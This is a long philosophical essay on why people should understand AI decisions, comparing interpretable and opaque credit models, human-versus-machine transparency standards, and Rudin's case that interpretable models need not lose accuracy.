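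Suzana Alpsancar and three colleagues at Paderborn University raise a related doubt in *Explanation needs and ethical demands* (2024), where they warn against the slogan that only explainable AI is good AI. They observe that explanations are not always useful, appropriate or even wanted, and conclude that explainability is a means to certain ends. Their observation is correct, but it does not rule out constitutive value, because explanation could be an essential part of some practices and unnecessary in others, just as being heard is part of a fair trial but not of an ordinary purchase.

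### A just society that nobody understands

In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Vredenburgh imagines an unjust society in which some people are trustworthy, all-knowing oracles. One predicts that the society will become just within five years, and it does, because a central algorithmic system now administers the laws and distributes benefits and burdens. Everyone knows from the oracle's prediction that the society is just, but the system is too complex for anyone except the oracles to understand, so nobody else knows why it is just. Vredenburgh expects many readers to find this society objectionable, and they cannot be objecting to injustice, because the society is just by stipulation.

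Vredenburgh explains the reaction with what she calls a practical orientation, a person's considered stance of endorsement, indifference or opposition towards the institutions they live under. She takes from Hegel the idea that people are fully free only if they can see their social world as worthy of endorsement. If it is not worthy, seeing it accurately is still a kind of freedom. Similarly, if a supposed friend is only pretending for personal gain, it is better to know this than to enjoy the deception. People in the oracle's society endorse institutions that deserve it, but they rely on someone else's word that the institutions deserve it.

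Vredenburgh's example of the opposite is compulsory schooling. A pupil who understands why it is good for children to spend so much time at school can see the point of being a pupil, and can find meaning in the role that she would otherwise miss. Vredenburgh clearly claims constitutive value here, since she says that having such an explanation is part of having a practical orientation, not a tool for acquiring one. Following Korsgaard, she adds that explanations of this kind are finally valuable but not valuable "in and of themselves", because they get their value from the value of relating to one's society in a certain way.

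However, the oracle story does not hold every effect of understanding fixed. Vredenburgh herself says that people who understand their institutions can draw conclusions about new situations and decide what to do when their role does not specify it. A teacher who knows what schools are for will probably better handle a problem the rules do not mention. Readers who dislike the oracle's society may be reacting to the loss of such benefits.

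To remove them, suppose the oracles also give every citizen correct advice whenever something unexpected comes up. Teachers then act exactly as they would if they understood the schools. This version will seem worse than the original to many people, because the citizens now depend on the oracles for everything. That supports Vredenburgh, but the case is so remote from ordinary life that reactions to it should not carry much weight.

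Vredenburgh's argument also gives only limited support to interpretable models. The explanations she has in mind concern what an institution is for and whether it is just, and they seldom include algorithmic details. If no one's freedom before trial should depend on having money for bail, people can see what is wrong with a bail algorithm without knowing why it set a particular sum. An algorithm's rules do sometimes matter. Under Indiana's automated welfare system, the number of denied applications doubled to more than a million in three years. She thinks that knowing the system counted any paperwork error as "failure to cooperate" helps reveal that its function was to police and punish the poor. But this requires only functional transparency, or knowledge of the system's high-level rules.

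She concludes that isolation is a greater threat to people's understanding of their working lives than technical opacity. She describes Ayesha, a worker in Hyderabad whom an online platform pays to judge whether two photographs show the same Uber driver. People who do such small tasks often do not know what larger product they are contributing to and have few colleagues to ask, so an interpretable model would not help them much.

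This seems right about Ayesha, but Vredenburgh may not worry enough about neural networks. The bank's engineers lack functional transparency, and a network that nobody can follow is an obstacle wherever people need to know the rules to judge the institution.

### Explanation between persons

Another moral argument is based on what people owe each other as equals. In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) borrow Korsgaard's idea that a moral duty must have authority over both parties. Someone can hold another person to French law only if both are subject to it. Likewise, a small-business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits must accept that the bank employee could make the same demand if they changed places.

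Brand and Nannini infer that both parties must be the kind of being that could occupy either role, and that both must share their reasons. An AI system meets neither condition. It does not justify its conduct by moral norms as people do, and it lacks the mortality and insecurity that shape how people see things. So the duty to the applicant stays with the human who uses the system. If she endorses an output without knowing what supports it, the only reason she can offer is that the system produced it, and Brand and Nannini think she then acts as an instrument of the system. An explanation lets her judge whether the reasons are good and adopt or reject them.

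At Bank A, an officer can tell the applicant that she owes too much for her income and that this is a good reason not to lend to her. An officer at Bank B makes the same decision but can't tell her this. If relations in which people share reasons are good in themselves, Bank A has something good that Bank B lacks, even if their results are the same, and the officer's understanding is part of it. Brand and Nannini describe the value of explanation tools as instrumental. That is compatible with this view, because software can be a means to an exchange of reasons of which understanding is itself a part.

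A reliabilist would say that the officer at Bank B has a reason: the network predicts repayment well. Similarly, a doctor who acts on a laboratory result does not become an instrument of the laboratory. Brand and Nannini therefore go too far when they call every such endorsement arbitrary. But a reason that satisfies the officer may not satisfy the applicant. She asked the bank to judge her application on its merits, and the bank could answer "the network is usually right" whatever she had written on the form.

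Robinson (2022), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, doubts that institutions can take part in this kind of relation. Drawing on work by Lazar, he gives two reasons why explanations might matter apart from their results, one of which is answerability. A worker who refuses to tell a colleague why he borrowed her mug may thereby deny that he answers to her as a moral equal. Robinson thinks this applies best between individuals, since respecting someone as an equal requires mental states that a bank does not have. He accepts that individual employees may have them, but people mostly deal with the bank as an entity. He therefore thinks that most people who deal with large institutions mainly need to challenge and improve decisions, which existing post-hoc methods can help them do. End-of-life care is different because an explanation there can express respect for the patient.

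Robinson's other reason is that explanations show whether someone acted on the right considerations. He mentions John Stuart Mill's case of a man who saves another from drowning in the hope of a reward. The rescue is right, but the rescuer deserves less praise. This shows that motives matter apart from results, but not that explanations do. If a bank refuses a loan for proper reasons and nobody learns what they were, the bank has still acted on proper reasons. The explanation is only evidence of something valuable, so its value is instrumental, and this second reason fails the isolation test that answerability passes.

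An explanation can also appear respectful without being so. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) examines four functions of giving reasons in law and concludes that explanations for the end users of AI systems can fulfil only one, enhancing the decision-maker's authority. It also warns that people could use such explanations to manipulate those who receive them. A bank whose letters merely make its refusals look well founded has not entered into any exchange with its customers.

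### Opaque tools and moral character

Khalili's own argument comes from virtue ethics, which asks what kind of character people should develop. His premises are that opaque AI suits users who do not care about understanding the decisions that influence their lives, and that such users do not realise their moral capacity. He concludes that opaque AI is inappropriate for people who give high priority to realising that capacity.

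To support the claim about suitability, Khalili uses the philosopher Hans Radder's idea that a technology works reliably only if the people around it behave in ways that let it work. An opaque hiring system runs smoothly as long as nobody insists on answers it cannot provide. Khalili mentions a plan by Iran's science ministry to use AI in recruiting university staff, which officials said would prevent arbitrary judgements. Applicants who asked about the criteria would hinder the process. He also draws on Michel Foucault's view that institutions and objects help shape the people who live with them, so users of opaque systems may gradually stop asking questions.

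The premise about moral capacity relies on a virtue that the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral perspective. Someone with this virtue reliably notices what is morally important in a situation and understands how it fits into the whole. Khalili argues that a person without it cannot practise justice, honesty or care properly, because she does not see where they apply.

Khalili's conclusion is weak as it stands. Lifts suit people who do not care about exercise, but athletes can use them without becoming unfit. Similarly, a conscientious doctor might use an opaque test for one question and exercise her judgement on everything else. Khalili needs the further claim that opaque tools make their users less thoughtful. He supports this causal claim with social theory rather than with observations of doctors or loan officers before and after they began using such tools.

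It also makes the argument instrumental. If the staff of both banks are equally wise and remain so, the argument gives no reason to prefer Bank A. Khalili would accept this, since he says that the bad effects of opaque AI result from using it in particular contexts. A virtue ethicist who wanted a non-instrumental argument could say that judging well is part of living well, and that an officer who merely passes on the network's outputs is not judging. That argument would be close to Colaner's argument from actualization, and would likewise give understanding constitutive value.

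Khalili wants users to have what he calls qualitative understanding, which means grasping what a system's use implies for their lives without doing its calculations. Job applicants should know, for instance, which parts of their CVs raise or lower their chances. He does not demand a model that people can follow step by step, and he thinks post-hoc explanations can provide qualitative understanding. So even if his argument succeeds, a hospital or employer could keep its black box and add explanations to it.

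### What a good source adds to a true belief

The epistemic argument begins with a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. Socrates points out that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there just as well as a guide who knows the road, so it is unclear why knowledge should be worth more than true opinion.

The puzzle is especially awkward for reliabilists. Goldman's espresso machine comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who used it to argue against them. A good espresso tastes no better just because a reliable machine made it. Similarly, a true belief seems no more valuable for having come from a reliable process. Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the value of truth appears to swamp the value of whatever made truth likely. If dose-AI calculates the right dose, its reliability does not make that dose any more correct.

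Goldman and Erik Olsson replied that a reliable process will probably give whoever has it further true beliefs. That is enough reason for a hospital to value reliability, since it cannot tell in advance which doses are right and has no better guide. But the reply makes reliability valuable only as a means, so the swamping problem leaves open whether anything besides truth is worth having for its own sake when people form beliefs.

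Jonathan Kvanvig thinks understanding is valuable in itself. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), he argues that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than its parts, such as true belief. To understand a subject is to grasp how the pieces of information about it fit together and explain one another. He imagines someone who has read about the Comanche and can correctly answer any question about why they dominated the southern plains of North America. If the reader's information is accurate only by luck, he may not have knowledge, but Kvanvig thinks he still understands. The value of understanding would then lie in the grasp of connections and not in the source of the beliefs, so it does not seem to be affected by the swamping problem, the objection that a reliable source adds no value to a belief that is already true.

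Duncan Pritchard also argues that understanding is valuable for its own sake, because he considers it an achievement. An achievement is a success that comes from a person's own ability, and he thinks it is valuable for its own sake if it takes considerable skill or overcomes a serious obstacle. People can often get knowledge by taking somebody's word for it, whereas understanding requires them to work something out. If a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring, the boy may now know why it burned down, but he does not understand why, since he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard therefore regards understanding as an achievement, which knowledge often is not.

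In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (2006), Stephen Grimm argues that understanding why something happened is a kind of knowledge of its causes, and that luck can undermine it as it undermines other knowledge. If he is right, the lucky reader does not understand the Comanche, and Kvanvig cannot escape the swamping problem by separating understanding from knowledge. Kvanvig could still say that grasping connections makes this kind of knowledge especially valuable, but he would then need to explain why that grasp is good as an end, and not just because it lets people answer more questions.

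We can apply the isolation test by comparing two imaginary loan officers. One has memorised the network's decision on every possible application. The other can follow the points sheet, which gives the same decisions. They have the same true beliefs about who gets a loan, and they treat every applicant identically. If the second officer is better off in any way, it must be because she understands. The comparison doesn't depend on any larger good, such as fairness or respect, so this is the only argument that could show understanding to be valuable as an end without making it part of something else.

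Understanding a model may have very little value in itself, though. People care about understanding evolution or the causes of a war, but a credit-scoring sheet is dull, and the officer who understands it has learned mainly how one bank adds up points, and perhaps not much about lending. A doctor who fully understood the 1990s rule about asthma and pneumonia would understand the model, but he would misunderstand the disease if he took the rule at face value.

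Pritchard's account also has the odd consequence that, if the aim were to produce valuable achievements of understanding, the bank might do better to keep the network and invite researchers to study it. A points sheet is easy to understand, so understanding it is hardly an achievement. A researcher who spent five years working out how the network reaches its decisions would have achieved far more.

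### Whether the intuition is only a habit

Almost all these arguments rely on the intuition that Bank A is better than Bank B. A sceptic can explain the intuition without supposing that it is true. In ordinary life, people who understand the rules they live under catch more mistakes and plan better, so they learn to want understanding and keep wanting it even when someone stipulates that it makes no difference, much as misers come to love money for itself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *Explanation as Orgasm* (1998), suggests that the satisfaction of finding an explanation may have evolved because it motivates people to look for causes, as sexual pleasure motivates them to reproduce.

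A defender can answer that the origin of a preference does not show that the preference is mistaken. Affection for friends presumably also spread because allies are useful, yet few people conclude that friendship matters only as a source of help. The sceptic's explanation could apply to nearly everything people value as an end, so on its own it gives no special reason to doubt that understanding is valuable in itself.

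The defender can also argue that people want understanding even when it brings no practical gain. Bereaved parents often want to know exactly why their child died even when the knowledge will not help anyone, and amateur astronomers want to know why a distant star exploded. These examples show that people's concern for understanding is not just a calculation about benefits, but they do not refute the sceptic, because a habit formed where understanding is useful could easily extend to cases where it is not. The sceptic's explanation most weakens arguments that rest only on the intuition, such as the comparison between the two loan officers. Arguments that connect understanding with fair treatment or answerability have independent support, because most people already accept that these matter.

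### Whose understanding counts

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, says that writers on AI ethics have not settled who explanations are for, or the moral status and purpose of explicability. The arguments above give different answers to the first question. Suppose an engineer at Bank B works out the network's lending rule and tells nobody. For Kvanvig and Pritchard, this is good because somebody now understands the rule. But the applicant still does not, so Colaner's complaint still applies.

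Now suppose the engineer tells the loan officers the rule, but the bank forbids them to tell customers. The officers can exercise their judgement, which is what Khalili wants for users. Brand and Nannini would be only partly satisfied, because the officers have reasons they are not allowed to share. The requirements of the arguments from participation and knowledge are met only when the applicant learns the rule. Robinson thinks that people in the applicant's position have the strongest claim to an explanation, since the decisions affect them most directly.

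A fourth answer is the public. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that the public's ability to check whether power is legitimate both protects and realises freedom, equality and collective self-determination. On this view, public understanding is both a means to these values and part of them. Lazar also argues that whether an explanation is adequate depends on the audience's goals and abilities. For example, someone building a Lego model of Hogwarts needs instructions, and an explanation that satisfies an expert may mean nothing to a layperson. An institution that satisfies one audience may therefore still owe others an explanation.

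Most customers of Bank A will probably never read the points sheet. If only actual understanding has value, Bank A is hardly better than Bank B for those customers. Defenders of the moral arguments can reply that they value the opportunity to understand, just as a fair trial requires that the defendant have a chance to speak, even if she stays silent. Kvanvig and Pritchard cannot give this reply, because customers achieve nothing by having a sheet they don't read.

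### From value to duty

Even if understanding is valuable in itself, it doesn't follow that a bank must provide it. Music is plausibly valuable in itself too, and banks have no duty to provide it. A duty requires some further connection between the bank and the person who would benefit, so the epistemic argument creates almost no duties. At most, it gives the bank a reason to let curious people look at its model.

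Constitutive value leads to a duty more easily. If a bank owes its applicants fair treatment, and if fair treatment partly consists in letting them understand its decisions, then it owes them that understanding. A critic has to deny one of these premises, and the lottery and the jury trial suggest that the second is more doubtful. Vredenburgh limits the duty to making explanations available. She thinks institutions do not have to ensure that people understand them. Because people differ in knowledge and ability, ensuring that everyone understands could be intolerably expensive, and it would also intrude on those who would rather spend their time on something else.

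There may also be no explanation to give, as Taylor warns. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the bank cannot have a duty to explain a network it cannot understand. But it could have a duty not to use the network, just as someone who can't keep a promise should not make it. This duty would be much more demanding, because the bank would have to give up whatever the network does better.

The literature offers little guidance on how much understanding is worth, and therefore on how much we should give up for it. A poster for *Freedom at Work* describes explanations as morally weighty even against claims of fairness, but does not compare their weight with that of lives. In the screening example, an opaque test finds seven more ill people among 10,000 than an interpretable one. If each missed illness shortens a life by two years, choosing the interpretable test loses 14 years in total,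 or about 12 hours for each person screened. Perhaps some people would give up half a day of life for a test they could follow, but many would not give up ten minutes.

The average loss of 12 hours also hides how unevenly the loss is spread. Seven people lose two years each, while the others get a test whose workings most of them will never look at. By Vredenburgh's own standard for tolerable burdens, the seven have the serious complaints. If understanding has only the modest value of an achievement, those complaints should outweigh it. A defender of constitutive value has a stronger case, since people sometimes accept worse results for the sake of fair procedures, as when a court acquits a defendant who is probably guilty. But patients mostly go to a screening clinic to find out whether they are ill, and it would be hard to persuade the seven that giving them a test that missed their illness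 showed them more respect.

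## Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

Bank A and Bank B both use models, but the usual alternative to a network is a loan officer, and nobody can fully follow what happens in her brain either. If people accept her decisions, it seems unfair to reject the network because it is opaque. Defenders of this parity argument can still value understanding. They object to requiring it for machines but not for people.

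### The parity argument

The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that AI is held to a higher standard of transparency than people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The argument resembles London's point that doctors prescribe treatments they cannot explain, but it concerns decision-makers nobody can explain rather than treatments.

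Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with evidence that people often do not know why they decide as they do. They quote a researcher who thinks that a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-groomed young applicant than to a dishevelled one. A checker who did this would probably tell the dishevelled applicant that the reason was his income, and might believe it. Judges have to give reasons, but a judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search the precedents for a way to justify it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, however the judge arrived at it.

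An experiment by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues shows how easily people make up reasons. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give some participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

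This shows that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not how often they do so when nobody has tampered with their choice, or when the decision depends less on taste. A loan officer who adds up an applicant's debts on a form has a record of at least part of what she considered. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that human decisions are often opaque than the claim that they are always as opaque as a neural network's.

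Zerilli and colleagues object to requiring explanations of a system's inner workings, because nobody asks this of people. They do not oppose a right to explanation itself. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends are satisfied to hear that she wants to buy a house and believes she spent too much last week. An account of her neurons would not help them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the design stance, which explains how a thing's parts work together, and the physical stance, which applies the laws of physics.

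Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI should resemble the one Mary's friends accept. For instance, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They criticise a House of Lords committee that wanted a "full and satisfactory explanation" from any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Judges and doctors could not meet that standard if it required an account of their own inner workings.

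Zerilli and colleagues would set the standard by what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. One might object that a single model can decide millions of cases, whereas an officer decides a few each day. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country.

People may demand more of algorithms partly because they overestimate how well they understand each other. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues give this explanation, according to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society. In three of their experiments, people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers.

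### Reasons for a stricter standard

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh use the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, to defend a double standard. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on one sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. The sensor failed, and the system pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know that a single faulty sensor could cause this, which is a fact about the design. An explanation from the intentional stance, that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it, would leave that fact out. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can redesign an algorithm but cannot rewire a brain, so they bear more responsibility for how the algorithm works.

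The example shows that explanations by beliefs and desires are sometimes not enough. It less clearly supports a double standard, because Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the same can be true of people. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, her condition explains the swearing better than any desire to insult people. The difference between machines and people is mostly that engineers can usually find out more about a program's design than neuroscientists can about a brain's.

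Feasibility is a good reason to ask more of machines, and Zerilli and colleagues themselves accept that consequential decisions should be as transparent as possible where this requires little sacrifice. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy. A bank can store every number its network computes, but it could not reasonably scan its officer's brain. Someone could therefore value understanding equally in both cases and still demand more of it from the network, because getting it there takes less effort and intrudes less on privacy.

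Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks cannot be described in terms of beliefs and desires. They imagine a network with 1,200 inputs that recognises pictures of dogs. Its answer depends partly on the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another, multiplied by a third pixel's value and by the cube root of a fourth. Nobody knows how to translate this into a belief about dogs, so they conclude that people must describe the network's design instead. That might help an engineer, but a formula like this would be as useless to our loan applicant as the network's weights. If her bank's network is like this, the argument gives the bank more reason to use a different model than to send her the formula.

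Hill accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but rejects the second premise. In his view, what matters is whether a decision-maker's hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, and people have observed each other for a long time. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. Some writers fear that an AI system might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. Hill also worries that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. An auditor who suspects a loan officer of prejudice knows to check how she treats applicants of different races, but might never think to check whether a network penalises people who apply after midnight on an old phone.

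This is a good reason to be more careful with machines, but Hill exaggerates how uniform people are. Two officers may disagree about the same application, and one officer may decide it differently after lunch, whereas an unchanged network will normally give the same answer each time. Hill's standard also makes transparency a means. If regulators had other good evidence that a network was stable and safe, his argument would give them no further reason to demand that anyone understand it. He rightly says that his standard is not a double standard, since he would apply it to people too if their hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable as machines' are.

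### Reasons that people live up to

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that people's stated reasons can become true even if they began as inventions. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant and says the applicant had too little experience. If she hires someone with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People learn from childhood to avoid such criticism by acting in line with the reasons they give. Stating a reason is therefore partly a commitment, and it makes the speaker easier to predict.

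A post-hoc explanation usually doesn't change how the model it describes behaves. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while a separate explanation program reports that it uses age. Suppose the two factors would give the same prediction for 900 of every 1,000 prisoners. The explanation will suggest the wrong prediction for the other 100 until someone corrects the program. A parole officer who was influenced by ethnicity but cited age would also start with 100 decisions that didn't match her stated reason. If she then tried to follow that reason and changed 60 of those decisions as a result, only 40 mismatches would remain.

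Later experiments give Peters some support. When participants who had defended the wrong face chose again between the same two photographs, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another study, participants rated a political statement, and the experimenters then misled some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite view. Many accepted this and justified the view they had never held. The change in their views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. These results suggest that giving a reason can shape what people think afterwards, but they don't establish that it shapes how officials decide later cases. Peters knew of no study that had directly compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

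The officer's effort to use age helps prisoners whose cases come up later, but it comes too late for the prisoner she has just turned down, who still has a false explanation. A stated reason also restrains an official only if somebody compares her decisions. A prejudiced manager could reject black applicants for lack of experience, overlook the same lack in white applicants, and escape criticism because no colleague sees both sets of files.

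Perhaps a bank, rather than its network, could make the commitment. If it tells an applicant that her debts were too high, it could promise to approve her once she reduces them to a stated level, whatever the network then predicts. She could plan around that promise as she could around an officer's word. Recent language models are also a partial exception to Peters's contrast, because a model's earlier text is part of the input for what it writes next. A reason given early in a conversation can therefore influence later answers, but this is far from a lasting commitment that others can enforce.

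Peters argues that people may trust a machine's explanation because they assume, as they would with a person, that the machine will try to live up to it. He does not conclude that human decisions are always more transparent or trustworthy. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting AI in science may be too demanding, since scientists who generalise from evidence always risk being wrong.

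### The symmetry thesis

Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen agree with Zerilli and colleagues that people and machines should face the same standard, but they want explanations from both. Their "symmetry thesis" is that an automated decision is not morally special just because a machine made it. If an overworked doctor phones a patient to say she needs heart surgery but gives no reason, she has the same complaint as a patient who gets the same unexplained news from an algorithm.

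They also doubt that purely automated decisions exist, because people choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide to use the system. When the US Congress wanted answers about Facebook, it summoned Mark Zuckerberg. A right to explanation similarly lets the people affected call on the humans behind the machine to account for it.

Jongepier and Keymolen base the right on deliberative agency, the ability to form judgements and act on plans for one's own reasons. The patient cannot sensibly agree to surgery, refuse it or seek a second opinion unless she knows why her doctor recommends it. They think people are owed such knowledge when it is important to their goals or way of life, and when some person or institution has it or is responsible for providing it. Nobody wrongs the patient by failing to tell her about undiscovered particles, since nobody knows about them, and not hearing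 about a closed roundabout would be a trivial loss.

Withholding an explanation has been compared with lying. A borrower who falsely promises to repay gets the lender to hand over money on terms she never accepted. Likewise, a doctor who answers a patient's question with technical details the patient cannot use prevents her from making a real choice about her treatment. The comparison is strongest when the person still has a choice to make. It is weaker for a loan applicant who has already decided never to borrow again, though she may still think the bank has treated her badly.

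The right could also be very broad. Jongepier and Keymolen think people are entitled to know why a friend is late, whereas Vredenburgh's version applies only to powerful institutions that people cannot easily avoid. Few people would want the law to enforce explanations between friends. But the symmetry thesis is compatible with a narrower right, as long as the limits depend on the decision's importance and the relationship between the parties, not on whether a machine was involved.

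### Whether a model has reasons

If machines should give the same kind of explanation as people, they may need to have reasons, and Taylor doubts that they do. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that it is enough if treating a model as though it had beliefs and desires helps people predict what it will do. A machine that takes over a human job should, other things being equal, meet the norms for people in that job. Judges and councils explain their decisions by what they believed and wanted. A council that bans tall buildings might say that it wanted to protect nearby parks and believed the ban was necessary, and nobody would expect it to describe what happened in the councillors' brains.

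Zerilli applies this to a network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to predict reoffending. Suppose it "believes" that offenders over 21 are high-risk if their offence scores above 8 for seriousness, that people with many past offences are high-risk, and that well-behaved prisoners are low-risk. Anyone could then predict that it would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old as low-risk if his only offence scored 7. If the network instead linked criminality with Hispanic heritage and a brother's conviction for picketing, a prisoner could challenge its rating on that basis. Zerilli does not claim that the network literally has beliefs, and he accepts highly idealised explanations of this kind if they track its behaviour well enough.

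Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also want AI systems to provide reasons, specifically motivating reasons, the kind that Vredenburgh's intentional explanations give. Such reasons can be mistaken, as when a person eats spinach because she wrongly thinks it is a good source of iron. Baum and colleagues use the term loosely enough to cover machines. A system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in producing its recommendation.

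Baum and colleagues imagine a hiring manager, Herbert, who wants to keep an applicant called April in the running, but the system leaves her out of its top three. If Herbert doesn't know why, and his own reasons are not conclusive, he may have no good way to choose between his judgement and the system's. They argue that he is then not fully responsible for his decision. If he knew the system's reasons, he could see where he disagrees with them. Perhaps the system has recorded less work experience for April than he thinks she has, which he can check against her CV, or perhaps it gives the same experience a different weight.

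Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both proposals. Some theories hold that a reason explanation identifies states that caused or disposed someone to act. Graff argues it is unclear how such states in a black box could amount to regarding something as a point in favour of a decision. Other theories hold that a reason explanation shows why the decision looked good to the decision-maker. Whoever gives the explanation must then be able to answer further questions about why the considerations mattered, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff thinks black boxes and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. He recommends treating the explanations as causal, and warns that talk of reasons could lead users to expect too much and rely on the systems too heavily.

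Part of this dispute is about words, since Herbert can check April's work experience whether the low figure is called a cause of her low ranking or a reason for it. Graff's objection matters more when Herbert and the system agree on the facts. A human colleague who gave less weight to experience could tell him that the job is new and old habits might get in the way, and Herbert could argue with her. An explanation method can show him how much the ranking would change if April had two more years of experience, but not why two years should matter that much. Jongepier and Keymolen would put that question to the people who designed or chose the system, but those people cannot justify a rule they do not know.

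### Asking less of machines or more of people

If the parity argument succeeds, it shows that people are inconsistent when they accept opaque officials but reject equally opaque machines. They could become consistent by asking less of machines, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend, or by asking more of people. For example, the bank could make its loan officers use the points sheet, so that applicants could follow their decisions too. Consistency alone is not a reason to prefer either course. People's long tolerance of human opacity does not show that it is harmless, since they may have had no alternative.

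The argument is therefore compatible with every view of why understanding matters. Zerilli and colleagues even allow that transparency can become a democratic value in its own right. Someone who values understanding only for its results can consistently hold machines to a higher standard if understanding does more good with machines than with people, as Hill's worry about unfamiliar kinds of discrimination suggests. But someone who values understanding in itself must also count it as a loss when a human loan officer's reasoning is inscrutable.

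Adding a Bank C to the earlier comparison shows this. An officer there makes the same decisions as Bank B's network and, without realising it, invents her reasons afterwards. Nobody at either bank understands why it decides as it does. Many people would probably still prefer Bank C. If they change their minds on learning that her reasons are invented, their preference depended on an illusion of understanding. If they do not, they must value something else about dealing with a person, such as her ability to feel bound by what she says or to take the blame when she is wrong.

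Only Bank A's customers can follow how their bank decides, which suggests that human decision-makers are a poor benchmark for transparency. An interpretable model can be more transparent than either a network or an officer, so a bank could aim for more transparency than an officer provides if the points sheet predicted repayment about as well as the network.

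## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

If a points sheet can predict repayment as well as a network, the bank loses no accuracy by using the sheet, and even someone who thinks understanding is worth very little has a reason to choose it. London's argument gives no reason to prefer the network in that case, because he objects only to giving up accuracy. If the sheet makes more mistakes, someone has to say how many extra mistakes understanding is worth.

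According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Insisting on an interpretable model then means accepting lower accuracy. Suppose the network misjudges 2,000 of 10,000 applicants and the best points sheet misjudges 2,100. Using the points sheet would mean 100 more mistakes, some of them refusals of people who would have repaid and others loans that go bad.

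### A three-rule list and COMPAS

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the idea that interpretable models are usually less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she mainly criticizes post-hoc explanation, but she also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mostly about structured data, which comes in columns that mean something to people, such as income or number of late payments. With such data, she says, complex models often do no better than much simpler ones. She allows that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but says she has never come across such a task.

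Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rival from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
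- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The figures come from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), a paper Rudin co-wrote. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested the lists on each part in turn. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part to another, so the half-point difference means little.

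This is good evidence that courts don't need COMPAS, but weak evidence about whether complex models are more accurate. Rudin herself thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so it is a black box because it is secret rather than complex. CORELS also probably had an advantage, because it learned its rules from the same county's records, whereas experts designed COMPAS. Both get about a third of people wrong, and both wrongly predict arrest much more often for black people than for white people. But a defendant can read CORELS's first rule and object that it predicts his arrest because he is 19 and male.

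Rudin's example from credit scoring is a better test. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models predicted default just as well as black boxes on the competition's data. One team won a FICO prize for an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. If the invented bank's data are like FICO's, it can choose the points sheet over the network without losing accuracy.

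Good simple models can be hard to find. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimizes the share of people misclassified plus a penalty λ for each rule. In the comparison with COMPAS, λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least five more predictions per 1,000 people to be worth adding. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Older programs pick conditions one at a time and may use 200 where five would be enough. A bank that tries only such a program and gets a poor result has not shown that its task needs a black box.

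Complexity can also cause mistakes that an accuracy test does not measure. Rudin says that typing errors are common when staff fill in COMPAS forms. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. A rule list that needs only age, sex and prior offences would have an error in about 3% of cases. This advantage disappears if a computer fills in the form from accurate records.

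### The Rashomon set

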